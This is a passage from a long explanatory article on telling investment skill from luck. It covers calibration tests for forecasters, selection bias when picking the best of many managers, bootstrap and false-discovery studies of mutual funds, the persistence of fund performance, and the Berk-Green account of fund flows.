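The measure penalises the rare-loss fund severely after its loss but does not reveal the risk beforehand. With ρ set to 3, the fund's ten good years score 3.9% a year, almost the full 4%. Over twenty years that include one loss of 76%, the score is about −28% a year, although the average return is zero. A manager cannot raise her expected score through trades that carry no information, but an unskilled manager can still get a high score through luck.

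### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Forecasters who give probabilities face a similar problem. The most familiar check on them is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she said 70%, about 20% of the days for which she said 20%, and so on.

Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be well calibrated too, if she chooses her forecasts partly at random. If she follows a fixed rule, an opponent who controls the weather can defeat her by sending rain whenever she forecasts less than a 50% chance of it and sunshine otherwise. Randomizing prevents this because the opponent can't know exactly what she will forecast.

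In one such method, she keeps a running tally of how often it has rained after each probability she might state, in steps of 10 points. If the frequency of rain has matched one of these numbers on the days she stated it, she states that number again. Otherwise, she finds two neighbouring numbers, say 40% and 50%, such that it has rained too often on the "40%" days and too rarely on the "50%" days. Such a pair must exist because rain cannot fall on fewer than 0% of the "0%" days or more than 100% of the "100%" days. She picks one of the two at random, with odds chosen so that her past errors tend to cancel whether or not it rains. Over a long enough run, her forecasts match the frequency of rain to within the size of the steps, and smaller steps make the match closer.

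Calibration alone is weak evidence of knowledge. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes coded 0 or 1, is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second.

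The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, and the refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are among days that received the same forecast. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, treat refinement as the measure of expertise, because a client can repair poor calibration without any expertise. If it rains on half the days when a forecaster says 70%, he can learn to read her 70% as 50%. But he can't repair the forecasts of someone who says 50% every day, because they don't separate the wet days from the dry ones.

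Calibration still has some value, even if the forecasts contain little information. Foster and Hart show that a person who acts on calibrated forecasts would not have done better by switching to another action on all the days with the same forecast.

Harder tests can also be gamed. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster who knows a list of extra calibration checks in advance, such as separate ones for Mondays or for days after rain, can pass all of them at once. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to every test that gives a verdict by a fixed date and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

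His argument treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew the random process nature used to choose the weather, she could pass by reporting it, since the test passes anyone who states the truth. She therefore has a good reply to every random strategy of nature's. The minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games, then guarantees her a single random strategy that does just as well against every sequence of weather.

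These theorems concern the worst case, in which the ignorant forecaster knows the test beforehand and the test must allow for every conceivable process. Sandroni's argument also proves only that a winning strategy exists, not that it is easy to compute. *Testable forecasting* (2021) shows that a useful test may exist when the tester can rule out some processes. Even without such restrictions, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. By Sandroni's earlier theorem, however, that test cannot be guaranteed to give a verdict by any fixed date, so a client may have to decide without one.

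### Comparing two forecasters

Testing is more effective when there is a second forecaster to compare. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify her within a fixed time and with any desired reliability. The tester does not need to know them.

Such a test is based on a likelihood ratio. Suppose an informed forecaster correctly gives an 80% chance to one outcome each day, while her rival always says 50%. The ratio in her favour is multiplied by 1.6 (0.8 ÷ 0.5) each time that outcome occurs and by 0.4 (0.2 ÷ 0.5) each time it does not. If the outcome occurs on 16 of 20 days, the ratio is 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 47 to 1.

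When the informed forecaster's probabilities are true, the ratio in the rival's favour has an expected value of 1 and cannot fall below zero. By Markov's inequality, the rival has at most a one in twenty chance of finishing ahead by 20 to 1, whatever method he uses, including randomising. He can avoid falling behind only by making nearly the same forecasts as she does, in which case a client loses little by following him.

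In the same year, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a different comparison called cross-calibration. The tester groups the days by what both forecasters said. On days when one said 70% and the other 40%, the rain frequency can match at most one of them. An ignorant forecaster who must commit before seeing his rival's numbers cannot control these groups the way he can control his own tally.

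Both comparisons depend on at least one of the two forecasters being informed. If neither is, cross-calibration can at least reject both, but a likelihood ratio will still tend to favour one of them, and the client learns only which forecaster was less wrong.

In practice the second forecaster can be a simple benchmark, such as the historical frequency of rain. If the benchmark's probabilities are correct, nobody has more than a one in twenty chance of beating it by 20 to 1. This does not contradict Sandroni's theorem, because the test no longer passes everyone who knows the truth. For example, an expert on fair coins who always forecasts 50% will never beat a benchmark of 50%. A client loses nothing by rejecting her, since he could have used the benchmark instead.

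Rare events weaken even this comparison. Suppose a financial crisis has a 5% chance of occurring each year. One forecaster correctly says 5% every year and another says 0%. There is about a 60% chance that ten years pass without a crisis, as with the fund that hides a rare loss. If none occurs, the second forecaster has a perfect Brier score of 0, the first has 0.0025, and the likelihood ratio favours the second by about 1.7 to 1, even though his probability is wrong. The first crisis reduces the second forecaster's likelihood to zero, because he called it impossible. If he had said 1%, one crisis in ten years would put the first forecaster ahead by only about 3.5 to 1.

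## Judging a winner chosen from many

So far the pension fund has judged one manager on one record. Suppose instead that a consultant searches a database of 1,000 managers and recommends the one with the best ten-year record. That record is so good partly because it was picked as the best of 1,000, and the usual t-statistic doesn't account for this selection.

### The best of 1,000 unskilled managers

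Assume that none of the 1,000 managers has any skill and that each has a tracking error of 6%. Their average leads over ten years then form a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the centre. The best manager should therefore show an alpha of about

3.24 × 6% ÷ √10 ≈ 6.1% a year

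Her t-statistic would be 3.24. If the pension fund had picked her before seeing any returns, the chance of a result this good without skill would be about one in 1,700. But the consultant looked at 1,000 managers and kept the best.

| Unskilled managers searched | Expected best t-statistic | Expected best alpha, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.1% |
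| 10,000 | 3.9 | 7.3% |

The figures rise slowly, so a client needs only a rough idea of how many managers the consultant looked at.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of managers. If the client wants no more than a 5% chance that any of 1,000 unskilled managers passes, each manager must meet a one-in-20,000 standard, which means a t-statistic of about 3.9. This standard also excludes nearly all skilled managers. A manager with a true edge of 2 points has about one chance in 440 of meeting it in ten years, and by the record-length formula, her expected t-statistic would take 136 years to reach 3.9.

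### Simulating an industry without skill

Real funds differ in how much risk they take, and their returns do not follow neat bell curves. Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2006), in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, therefore used a bootstrap, a method that estimates the effect of chance by drawing at random from the observed data many times. They applied it to US stock funds from 1975 to 2002, in these steps:

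1. Regress each fund's monthly returns on the market, size, value and momentum factors. Keep the slopes and the residuals, which are the parts of each month's return that the regression does not explain.
2. Build an artificial history for the fund from its slopes and the actual factor returns, with alpha set to zero. Add residuals picked at random from the fund's own months, allowing repeats.
3. Run the regression on the artificial history. Any alpha it shows is luck.
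4. Repeat this for every fund, rank the results, and do the whole exercise thousands of times.

The ranked results show how many star funds to expect if nobody has skill. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (Blake, Caulfield and colleagues, 2017) reports the main finding that, among 1,788 funds, luck alone should have produced 9 with an alpha of 10% a year after expenses over five years, and 29 achieved it. Kosowski and colleagues called this "overwhelming evidence that some fund managers have superior talent in picking stocks". Taken at face value, the numbers suggest that about 20 of the 29, or roughly 1% of all funds, had skill, but they do not show which 20.

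The simulation draws each fund's luck separately, but many funds own the same stocks. Suppose 300 funds hold the same group of technology companies, and those companies have an unexpectedly good year. All 300 funds get lucky together, so chance will sometimes produce far more than 9 stars and sometimes hardly any. Leaving out this shared luck makes 29 look more surprising than it is.

Fama and French designed their bootstrap to preserve the luck that funds share. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, so every fund had a true alpha of zero. Then they drew 273 months at random, with repeats, from the 273 months between January 1984 and September 2006, and used the same months for every fund and every factor. If a run included a good month for technology stocks, all the funds that held them benefited. They repeated this 10,000 times with 3,156 funds. The table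 compares the average simulated t-statistics with the real ones, both estimated with the market, size and value factors.

| Position among funds | Simulated, zero alpha | Real, after fees | Real, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −1.32 | −2.34 | −1.72 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

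A manager whose true alpha after fees is zero has just enough skill to cover her costs. Fama and French simulated an industry made up entirely of such managers, and real funds did worse. Funds near the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year, but the 90th percentile was higher in about nine in ten simulation runs. Fama and French conclude that most of these funds were lucky and had a negative true alpha after fees. Only the top 3% of funds did about as well as the simulation, and their estimated alpha as a group was close to zero, which is what an investor could expect from a large, cheap index fund.

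Before fees, the real results are more spread out at both ends than luck alone would make them. The real 95th percentile was higher than the simulated one in 92% of runs, which suggests that some managers have real skill, while the low end suggests that others make decisions that lose money. To measure these differences, Fama and French gave the simulated funds true alphas with various spreads and looked for the spread that best reproduced the real results, which gave the standard deviation of 1.25 points. For funds with more than $1 billion, a standard deviation of about 0.75 points fitted the top end better, so much of the apparent skill belonged to very small funds.

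The two studies also differed in which funds and years they covered. Kosowski and colleagues included only funds that had lasted at least 60 months, which favours survivors, while Fama and French required 8 months. Fama and French reran the earlier study's period with their own method, this time including momentum. In the original study, the real 95th percentile after fees was higher than in more than 99% of simulation runs. That figure fell to 82% when luck was shared across funds in the simulations, and to 68% with Fama and French's own rules for including funds. For 1984 to 2006 it was only 24%. Fama and French suggest that skilled managers may have moved to hedge funds or become harder to detect among many mediocre newcomers, but the older data also have more errors.

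Blake and colleagues compared the two methods on 561 British stock funds, using data from 1998 to 2008. Under both methods, the average manager did not outperform after fees. Before fees, the share of managers who did no better than luck could explain was 95% under the Kosowski method and 100% under the Fama–French method, which allows for a wider range of results from luck.

### Testing the bootstraps on funds with known skill

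The real data cannot show which bootstrap is better, because nobody knows the funds' true alphas. For *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns: Reexamining the Evidence*, Harvey and Liu (2022) therefore created data with known alphas. They took the returns of 186 real funds from 1984 to 1988, removed the alphas, and gave a chosen share of the funds an alpha of a chosen size. They then shuffled the months, deleted some returns to imitate funds with short histories, and applied each method.

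When the data contain no skill, a test at the 5% level should wrongly detect it 5% of the time. The Kosowski method did so 8.5% to 23.2% of the time, depending on which percentile of the funds was tested. Over a longer sample, from 1984 to 2018, a test at the 10% level wrongly detected skill about 40% of the time at some percentiles.

The Fama–French method had the opposite problem and usually missed real skill. Harvey and Liu gave 5% of the funds an alpha equal to 0.75 times their yearly noise, more than twice the ratio of the pension fund's manager. At the 10% significance level, the method detected the presence of skill at most 15% of the time. The main cause is the treatment of young funds. Because the method draws months from the whole period, a fund with 23 months of returns may have only 11 in a given run. Regressions on so few months often produce huge t-statistics by chance, which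 the real funds' t-statistics then have to exceed.

Harvey and Liu propose two repairs. One is to use only funds with at least 60 months of returns, which raised the power at the very top of the ranking from 5.6% to 22.4%. The other keeps the younger funds but drops those with implausible t-statistics from each run, about 15 of 2,876. This brought the false alarm rate close to its intended level, except for the best fund. With these repairs, the evidence for skilled funds falls between that of the two original studies.

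Even 22.4% is low, and better statistics may not raise it much. In the simulations with complete five-year records, the best skilled fund had an average t-statistic of 2.94 and the best unskilled fund had 2.65, but the best unskilled fund had the higher alpha. Unskilled funds outnumber skilled ones by so much that the luckiest of them can match the best skilled funds.

### Counting the lucky funds

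The bootstraps test whether any skilled funds exist. *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) addresses how many there are. It estimates the share of funds passing a test that are false discoveries, meaning funds with a true alpha of zero that passed by luck.

Their method starts from each fund's p-value, the chance that a fund with zero alpha would show a t-statistic at least as far from zero, in either direction, as the one observed. If a fund's true alpha is zero, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but if its alpha is far from zero, the p-value will usually be close to 0. The analyst assumes that every fund with a p-value above, say, 0.5 has zero alpha. These should be half of all the zero-alpha funds, so the analyst doubles their number to estimate the total.

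Suppose that 375 of 1,000 funds have p-values above 0.5. The analyst infers that 750 have zero alpha. At a 10% significance level, 5% of those, or about 37, will have significantly positive estimated alphas by luck. If 56 funds have such alphas, about 19 are skilled and the other two-thirds are lucky.

Barras and colleagues applied the method to 2,076 US stock funds from 1975 to 2006. After expenses, they estimated that 75.4% of the funds had zero alpha, 24.0% had negative alpha and 0.6% had positive alpha, a share too small to distinguish from zero. Before expenses, 9.6% had positive alpha. They also estimated that the share of funds with positive alpha after expenses fell from 14.4% in early 1990 to 0.6% in late 2006.

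The estimate depends on skilled funds having p-values close to 0. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, argue that this fails because fund returns are so noisy. If 1,000 managers like the pension fund's candidate all had a true alpha of 2 points and a tracking error of 6%, about 310 of them would have p-values above 0.5 after ten years. The analyst would double this and wrongly conclude that 620 have no alpha.

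Their simulations, with records as long as those of real funds, gave similar results. The method classified 65% of funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% a year as having zero alpha, and 90% of those with true alphas of plus or minus 1%. In one simulated industry, only 6% of funds had zero alpha, but the method estimated 80%. Adding more funds did not help, because each new fund's record was just as noisy. Longer records helped, but even two hundred years of returns did not give accurate estimates when alphas were 1%.

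Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou also point to an inconsistency in the original results. Expenses average about 1% a year, so if 75% of funds have zero alpha after expenses, at least 75% should have positive alpha before expenses, but the same method gave a share of about 10%.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2020) replied under the same title. They had reproduced the critics' results, according to the 2019 working paper, but disputed the choice of parameters and period. With adjustments they considered reasonable, the bias over 1975 to 2006 was much smaller. With data up to 2018, the chance of misclassifying a fund with a 2% alpha fell from 65% to 32%. They also advise anyone using the method to check it carefully against their data, especially in small samples.

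### Trading strategies picked after many trials

The same problem arises inside a single firm. A researcher can test hundreds of trading rules on past prices in a day and show clients only the best. An analyst can count the losing funds in a good database, but failed trading rules usually stay on the researcher's computer.

In 2014 Bailey and López de Prado adapted their test of a Sharpe ratio to this case. The deflated Sharpe ratio compares the winning ratio with the best ratio that luck would be expected to produce in the same number of trials, instead of with zero. For N independent trials of worthless strategies, that threshold is approximately

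SR* = s × [0.42 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × z(1 − 1/(2.72 × N))]

Here, s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the results fall. The analyst then calculates how far the winning ratio lies above SR* in standard errors, with the usual corrections for skewness and fat tails. This gives a confidence level, and the required level is commonly 95%.

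Suppose a researcher presents a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of monthly returns that follow a bell curve. Worthless strategies measured over the same period would have yearly ratios with a standard deviation of about 0.45.

| Strategies tried | Best ratio expected from luck | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 95% |
| 100 | 1.13 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 54% |

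The returns are the same in every row. The strategy passes easily if it was the only one tested, barely passes if it was the best of ten, and has returns close to what luck would produce if it was the best of 1,000.

A hundred versions of one rule with slightly different settings amount to fewer than a hundred independent trials, so the analyst has to estimate how many separate ideas they represent. A larger problem is that the client may not know how many trials the researcher ran. If the researcher reports ten but ran 1,000, a confidence level of 54% will appear to be 95%. Returns from after the researcher chose the strategy avoid this problem because the search could not have used them.

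### What a pass says about one manager

To decide about a particular manager, the pension fund still needs a base rate, the share of all managers who are skilled. Suppose 5% of managers have a true alpha of 2 points and the rest have none. This is a simplification, but on Fama and French's bell curve a similar share of funds has an alpha of at least 2 points before expenses.

Among 1,000 such managers, 50 are skilled. Each has a 17% chance of a t-statistic of 2 or more after ten years, so about 8.6 of them pass. Of the 950 unskilled managers, 2.3% pass, or about 21.6. The chance that a manager who passes is skilled is therefore

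8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 21.6) ≈ 28%

Passing the test raises the chance of skill from 5% to 28%, so she is still more likely to be lucky than skilled.

| Share of managers with skill | Chance of skill after passing at 10 years | Chance of skill after passing at 36 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 18% |
| 5% | 28% | 54% |
| 10% | 46% | 71% |
| 20% | 65% | 85% |
| 50% | 88% | 96% |

Two clients can look at the same record, make no mistakes, and still disagree about whether to hire the manager, because they hold different beliefs about how common skill is. A client who believes that half of all managers are skilled can trust a ten-year pass, while one who believes that only 1% are skilled should doubt even a 36-year pass.

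The pension fund's candidate has a t-statistic of only about 1. A result of exactly that size is about 1.7 times as likely from a manager with a 2-point edge as from one with none. Her ten-year record therefore raises the chance that she is skilled from a base rate of 5% to about 8%.

For the consultant's winner, with a t-statistic of 3.24, the chance is about 48%. The client does not need to reduce this further to account for the search, because the base rate already accounts for the many unskilled managers who might have come first. This holds only if the base rate is right and the managers' luck is independent.

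In their earlier paper, Harvey and Liu proposed setting the t-statistic threshold to give a chosen rate of false discoveries, such as 5%. In this population, where 5% of managers have a 2-point edge, that threshold would be about 5.9. A skilled manager would have about a one in two million chance of reaching it in ten years. They also proposed a threshold based on the ratio of missed skilled managers to false discoveries, which suits a client who would accept some bad hires to avoid rejecting everyone.

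Information other than returns can change the base rate. If one in five managers with a certain kind of training or fund structure is skilled, one of them who passes a ten-year test has a 65% chance of being skilled instead of 28%. *Mutual Funds Conditional Performance Free of Data Snooping Bias* describes a version of the false discovery method that uses fund characteristics in this way. In simulations where the characteristics were informative, this version detected more of the funds with positive alpha.

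### Shrinking a record toward the group average

Managers do not really divide into those with 2 points of alpha and those with none. When skill varies by degrees, the client can shrink each record toward the average of the manager's group. The candidate's lead of 2 points became an estimate of 0.6 in this way, with a group average of zero. For any group average, the formula is

estimate = group average + weight × (record − group average)

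The weight is the share of variance that comes from skill, 0.30 for the candidate. The result is the average true alpha of managers in the group who would have the same record.

If the true alphas of the 1,000 managers in the consultant's database have a standard deviation of 1.25 points, the best ten-year record should show an alpha of about 7.4 points. Shrinking that figure gives an estimated true alpha of 2.2 points, give or take about 1 point. If none of the managers had any skill, the best record would still show about 6.1 points, and the right estimate would be zero. A client who sees only the winner's record can hardly tell these two cases apart, so the amount of shrinkage has to be estimated from the spread of results across all the managers.

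Estimates from noisier records shrink more. The average fund in Fama and French's sample had a standard error of 3.4 points a year, which gives a weight of 0.12. A fund with that standard error and a measured alpha of 5 points has an estimated true alpha of 0.6 points, the same as the candidate with a measured alpha of 2 points. Ranking by raw alpha would put the fund 3 points ahead.

It also matters which average the client shrinks toward. Before fees it is close to zero, but after fees the average fund in the same study had an alpha of about −0.9% a year. Suppose a fund with the average standard error has beaten its benchmarks by 3.3% a year after fees. If fees vary little between funds, its estimated true alpha is

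−0.9 + 0.12 × (3.3 + 0.9) ≈ −0.4% a year

This agrees with the bootstrap result that most funds near the 90th percentile could not cover their costs.

The formula assumes that true alphas follow a bell curve, so if a few managers are far better than the rest, it will shrink their records too much. Shrinking toward the average of all funds also makes little sense for a manager who clearly belongs to a different group, such as one who trades only small companies in markets that few others follow.

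### Few skilled managers, or few that anyone can identify

These corrections make it hard for any manager to prove skill, even if many have it. On Fama and French's bell curve, about 155 of 1,000 managers have a true alpha above the average fee of 1.27%. If all 1,000 have a tracking error of 6%, about 47 will have a t-statistic of 2 or more after ten years, but only about 26 of those will be among the 155. The test therefore misses 129 managers who are worth their fees and passes 21 who are not.

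A researcher who counted only the managers who passed could easily conclude that good managers are very rare. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou show that the false discovery method has the same weakness. Its estimates for real funds are consistent both with an industry in which most funds have zero alpha and with one in which most have alphas of 1% to 2%, positive or negative.

An investor who has only ten years of returns may end up in an index fund whether 155 of the 1,000 managers are worth their fees or only five. But the number matters to anyone deciding whether to look for better evidence. If it is 155, a less noisy way of judging managers could find many of the 129 that the test missed, but if it is five, even a perfect test would find no more than five.

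## Whether past winners keep winning

Researchers can look for signs of skill, without knowing which managers are skilled, by checking how managers with good records do in the next period. Because skill recurs while luck averages out, the group should again do better than other managers if some of its members are skilled. Researchers call this tendency persistence.

### How the test works

Researchers rank all funds on their results in one period, then measure the same funds over a later, non-overlapping period. If results are pure luck, a fund in the top half has a 50% chance of finishing there again, and a fund in the top quartile has a 25% chance. The chance that a top-quartile fund stays in the top quartile for four more years in a row is 0.25⁴, or 0.39%.

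Skill raises these figures only a little. Suppose true alphas follow Fama and French's bell curve, each fund has a tracking error of 6%, and luck is independent across funds. Then about 56% of the funds in the top half over five years would be in the top half again over the next five. One manager's record cannot reveal a difference that small, but the records of 1,000 funds usually can, if their luck really is independent.

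The sample also has to include funds that closed. Suppose 200 funds finish in the bottom half and, by luck, 100 of them do badly again. If 40 of those 100 close and the database drops them, the recovery rate will appear to be 63%, or 100 of the remaining 160 funds. The correct rate is 50%, because an investor choosing at the start could have bought any of the 200.

### Hot hands, momentum and costs

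Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, studied 1,892 US stock funds from 1962 to 1993, including 582 that had closed. Each January he sorted the funds into ten equal groups by the previous year's return, then followed each group for the next year. The top group beat the bottom group by 24 percentage points in the ranking year and by about 8 points in the following year.

Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1993), in *Hot Hands in Mutual Funds*, had already reported that winning funds tend to keep winning over short periods. Carhart wanted to know why. He used a factor regression and data on costs to divide up the gap between the groups, in percentage points a year:

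| Source of the gap | Best tenth minus worst tenth | Best tenth minus second-worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Size, value and momentum factors | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Fund expenses and trading costs | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Unexplained | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Total | 8.0 | 5.4 |

Momentum accounts for almost half of the 8 points. Stocks that had risen over the past year tended to keep rising for another year, and the top funds held many of these stocks. Carhart concluded that most of the funds had not sought them out. With hundreds of funds, some will own many of last year's winners by chance, and they benefit again if they don't sell. Funds that seemed to chase momentum did no better, because trading costs used up the gains.

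The advantage was also brief. More than 80% of the funds in the top tenth dropped out of it every year. After one year, the groups no longer differed significantly, except that the worst funds continued to do badly.

Nearly all of the unexplained gap lies between the two lowest groups. The worst tenth of funds charged 1.92% a year, compared with about 1.1% for the middle groups. It trailed by about twice its investment costs. Fees help poor results persist because they recur every year, regardless of luck. Carhart found that each extra percentage point of expenses was associated with about 1.5 points less return. The funds in the worst tenth were small, however, averaging $50 million to $80 million, so they held little of the public's money.

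One-year returns are noisy, so Carhart also ranked funds by their three-year alpha. Of the funds in the top tenth, 17% were still there in the next period, compared with the 10% expected from luck. Of those in the bottom tenth, 46% either stayed there or closed. The top funds as a group later had an alpha of about zero after costs, so they earned back their costs but gave investors nothing extra. Carhart treats even this as weak evidence of skill, because any flaw in the regression would affect both the ranking and the later measurement.

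The short-term advantage has since disappeared. Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, reproduced Carhart's results for his period but found no significant persistence from 1994 to 2018. The styles that had favoured past winners returned less, the winners invested less in them, and the winners' style-adjusted performance also fell. But the choice of benchmark matters. Mateus, Mateus and Todorovic adjusted alpha for each fund's benchmark and peer group, and the winners they identified still did better three years later.

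### The S&P scorecards

S&P Dow Jones Indices publishes a persistence test every year. (It earns money from index funds, which compete with the managers it ranks.) Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, report the share of leading US funds that stayed at the top in every later year:

| Test | Expected by chance | All US stock funds | Large-company funds | Small-company funds |
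|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quartile, 2023 to 2025 | 6.25% | 33.0% | 28.9% | 17.2% |
| Top half, 2023 to 2025 | 25% | 49.4% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Top quartile, 2021 to 2025 | 0.39% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Top half, 2021 to 2025 | 6.25% | 7.9% | 4.5% | 9.8% |

None of the 505 US stock funds in the top quartile in 2021 stayed there through 2025, but this is only weak evidence against skill. Chance alone would have left about two, and if the funds' luck was independent, there was a one in seven chance that none would remain. If the industry had as much skill as Fama and French's bell curve implies, between three and four would have remained on average, so this test barely distinguishes a skilled industry from an unskilled one.

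The three-year figure of 33% is also too high to be good evidence of skill. On the same bell curve, skill would raise the expected share only from 6.25% to about 7.6%.

The yearly figures suggest a different cause, which is that funds with similar holdings rise and fall together. Of the 505 funds in the top quartile in 2021, 177 stayed there in 2022, but only two of those stayed in 2023. Independent luck would have kept about 44 there. When the market keeps rewarding the same stocks, many managers look consistent, and a reversal drops nearly all of them from the top quartile at once. Morningstar (2026) reports a similar swing among emerging-market funds, where 70% of active funds beat their passive rivals in the year to June 2026, double the share of the year before.

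Any single edition of the scorecard is a poor guide to whether past winners keep winning. Di Gioia, Ganti and Malinowski, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024*, found that none of the top-quartile large-company funds of 2022 stayed in the top quartile for the next two years. In the same test a year later, 29% did. S&P Dow Jones Indices reported that 1.5% of top-quartile funds stayed in the top quartile throughout the five years to 2020, about four times the share expected by chance. In Europe, more funds than chance would predict spent all five years to 2025 in the top half. Edwards, Di Gioia and Smith, in *Europe Persistence Scorecard*, suggest that stock-market momentum may be part of the reason.

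Longer periods are less sensitive to a single run of the market. Among US stock funds in the top half over 2016 to 2020, 30% were in the top half again over 2021 to 2025. Luck alone could not have produced the 50% that Ganti and colleagues use for comparison, because about 11% of the funds had closed or merged by the end of the second period and another 25% had changed style. A better comparison is with the bottom-half funds, 29% of which moved into the top half, so a good five-year record made almost no difference.

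The top quartile did worse than that. Only 12% of its funds stayed in the top quartile, and 31% fell to the bottom. Only 5% of the previous bottom-quartile funds finished there again, but 23% had closed or merged, compared with 10% of the top quartile.

High-yield bond funds, which lend to riskier companies, are an exception. Of 38 in the top quartile over the first five years, 18 stayed there over the next five. Skill could explain this, but so could low fees or consistently holding riskier bonds. The sample is also small, with only 38 funds of one type.

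In a test by S&P Dow Jones Indices, choosing past winners doubled the chance of at least matching the indexes, but only from about 3% to 6%. The test used portfolios with 60% in stock funds and 40% in bond funds. By the end of 2024, 96.9% of the portfolios drawn from all active funds had trailed the equivalent mix of indexes, compared with 93.7% of those drawn only from funds in the top quartile over the five years to 2014.

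### A dispute over how to count losing funds

S&P's better-known SPIVA scorecard counts the funds that trail their benchmarks. In May 2026 Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley published a working paper arguing that it makes active funds look worse than they are. The Active Managers Council, part of a trade association for investment advisers, funded the work. The association's press release, *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026), lists three changes that they made to S&P's method:

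- They compared active funds with index funds that investors can buy, because nobody can own an index free of charge.
- They weighted funds by their assets, so a $5 billion fund counts for more than a $5 million one.
- They used the returns of closed funds up to the date of closure, while S&P counts every closed fund as a failure.

With these changes, the share of US stock funds that trailed over twenty years fell from 92% of funds to 55% of assets. For bond funds over ten years, it fell from 71% of funds to 37% of assets.

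In Financial Planning's *Investment scorecard 'systematically' understates active performance, study says*, an S&P spokesperson replied that the firm deliberately counts funds rather than assets to judge managers independently of fund size. The spokesperson added that active managers claim to beat the market, not a basket of index funds. In The Daily Upside's *Have We Been Looking at Active Performance All Wrong?*, Riley accepts that S&P calculates its figures correctly but argues that they are poorly suited to investors' decisions.

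Robin Powell of IFA, the index-investing firm, accepts the first change but disputes the other two, drawing on an analysis by Jeffrey Ptak of Morningstar. The largest 1% of funds held about 34% of all assets and charged roughly half as much as the smallest quarter of funds, so weighting by assets partly measures investors' preference for low fees. Ptak also found that 32 of the 78 high-yield bond funds that closed during a twenty-year period were ahead of their benchmark when they closed, but more than half of those 32 had existed for less than half the period. Their investors then had to find another fund, and the new method doesn't measure how the replacement performed.

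Morningstar's figures suggest that the first change, comparing active funds with real index funds, matters least. Morningstar also makes this comparison, but it counts funds rather than assets, and a fund must survive to count as a success. By that measure, only one active fund in four succeeded over the ten years to June 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026). That figure covers many types of fund, so it is not directly comparable with the figures for US stocks.

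The dispute is about how much money has beaten the index, and a different answer would not show that the same managers will beat it again. But whether we count funds or dollars also matters for persistence, because money tends to move towards funds that have done well.

### How investors can compete away a skilled manager's edge

Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004) that skilled managers can exist even if fund returns do not persist at all.

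The manager in the earlier example can earn at most $40 million a year from mispriced small companies. Suppose she now puts any money beyond her first $1 billion into the index and charges 1% of assets.

| Fund size | Gain over the index | Lead before fees | Lead after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $40 million | 4% | 3% |
| $2 billion | $40 million | 2% | 1% |
| $4 billion | $40 million | 1% | 0% |

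When the fund holds $1 billion, the manager's investors beat the index by 3 points a year. Other investors notice and send her money. Each new dollar dilutes the lead until, at $4 billion, investors can expect only the index's return and new money stops arriving. She is as skilled as before and now collects the whole $40 million in fees.

A second manager can earn only $10 million a year from her ideas and charges the same fee. Her fund stops growing at $1 billion. She has a quarter of the first manager's skill, yet both funds now have an expected alpha of zero after fees. A persistence test on their returns would show no difference between them.

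Investors do not know at the start how skilled a manager is, so they learn from her results. After a good year they raise their estimate of her skill and add money, and after a bad year they lower it and withdraw some. If they judge correctly and act quickly, the fund's size always matches their latest estimate, and its past returns cannot predict its next return after fees.

This would explain why Carhart's best funds only earned back their costs. It also fits Goyal and Wahal's finding that retirement plans hired managers after large gains, which then stopped. But we would also expect both results if the good records were mostly luck, so they do not show that Berk and Green are right.

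Other evidence fits their model less well. In Fama and French's study, the average fund trailed its benchmarks by about 0.9% a year, which would not happen if investors always moved their money until the expected alpha after fees was zero. Carhart's worst tenth of funds also kept doing poorly, which suggests that some investors leave slowly or not at all.

### Measuring skill in dollars

If growth hides skill in percentage returns, a researcher can measure it in dollars instead. In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015), Berk and Jules van Binsbergen defined a fund's value added as

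value added = lead over the benchmark before fees × fund size

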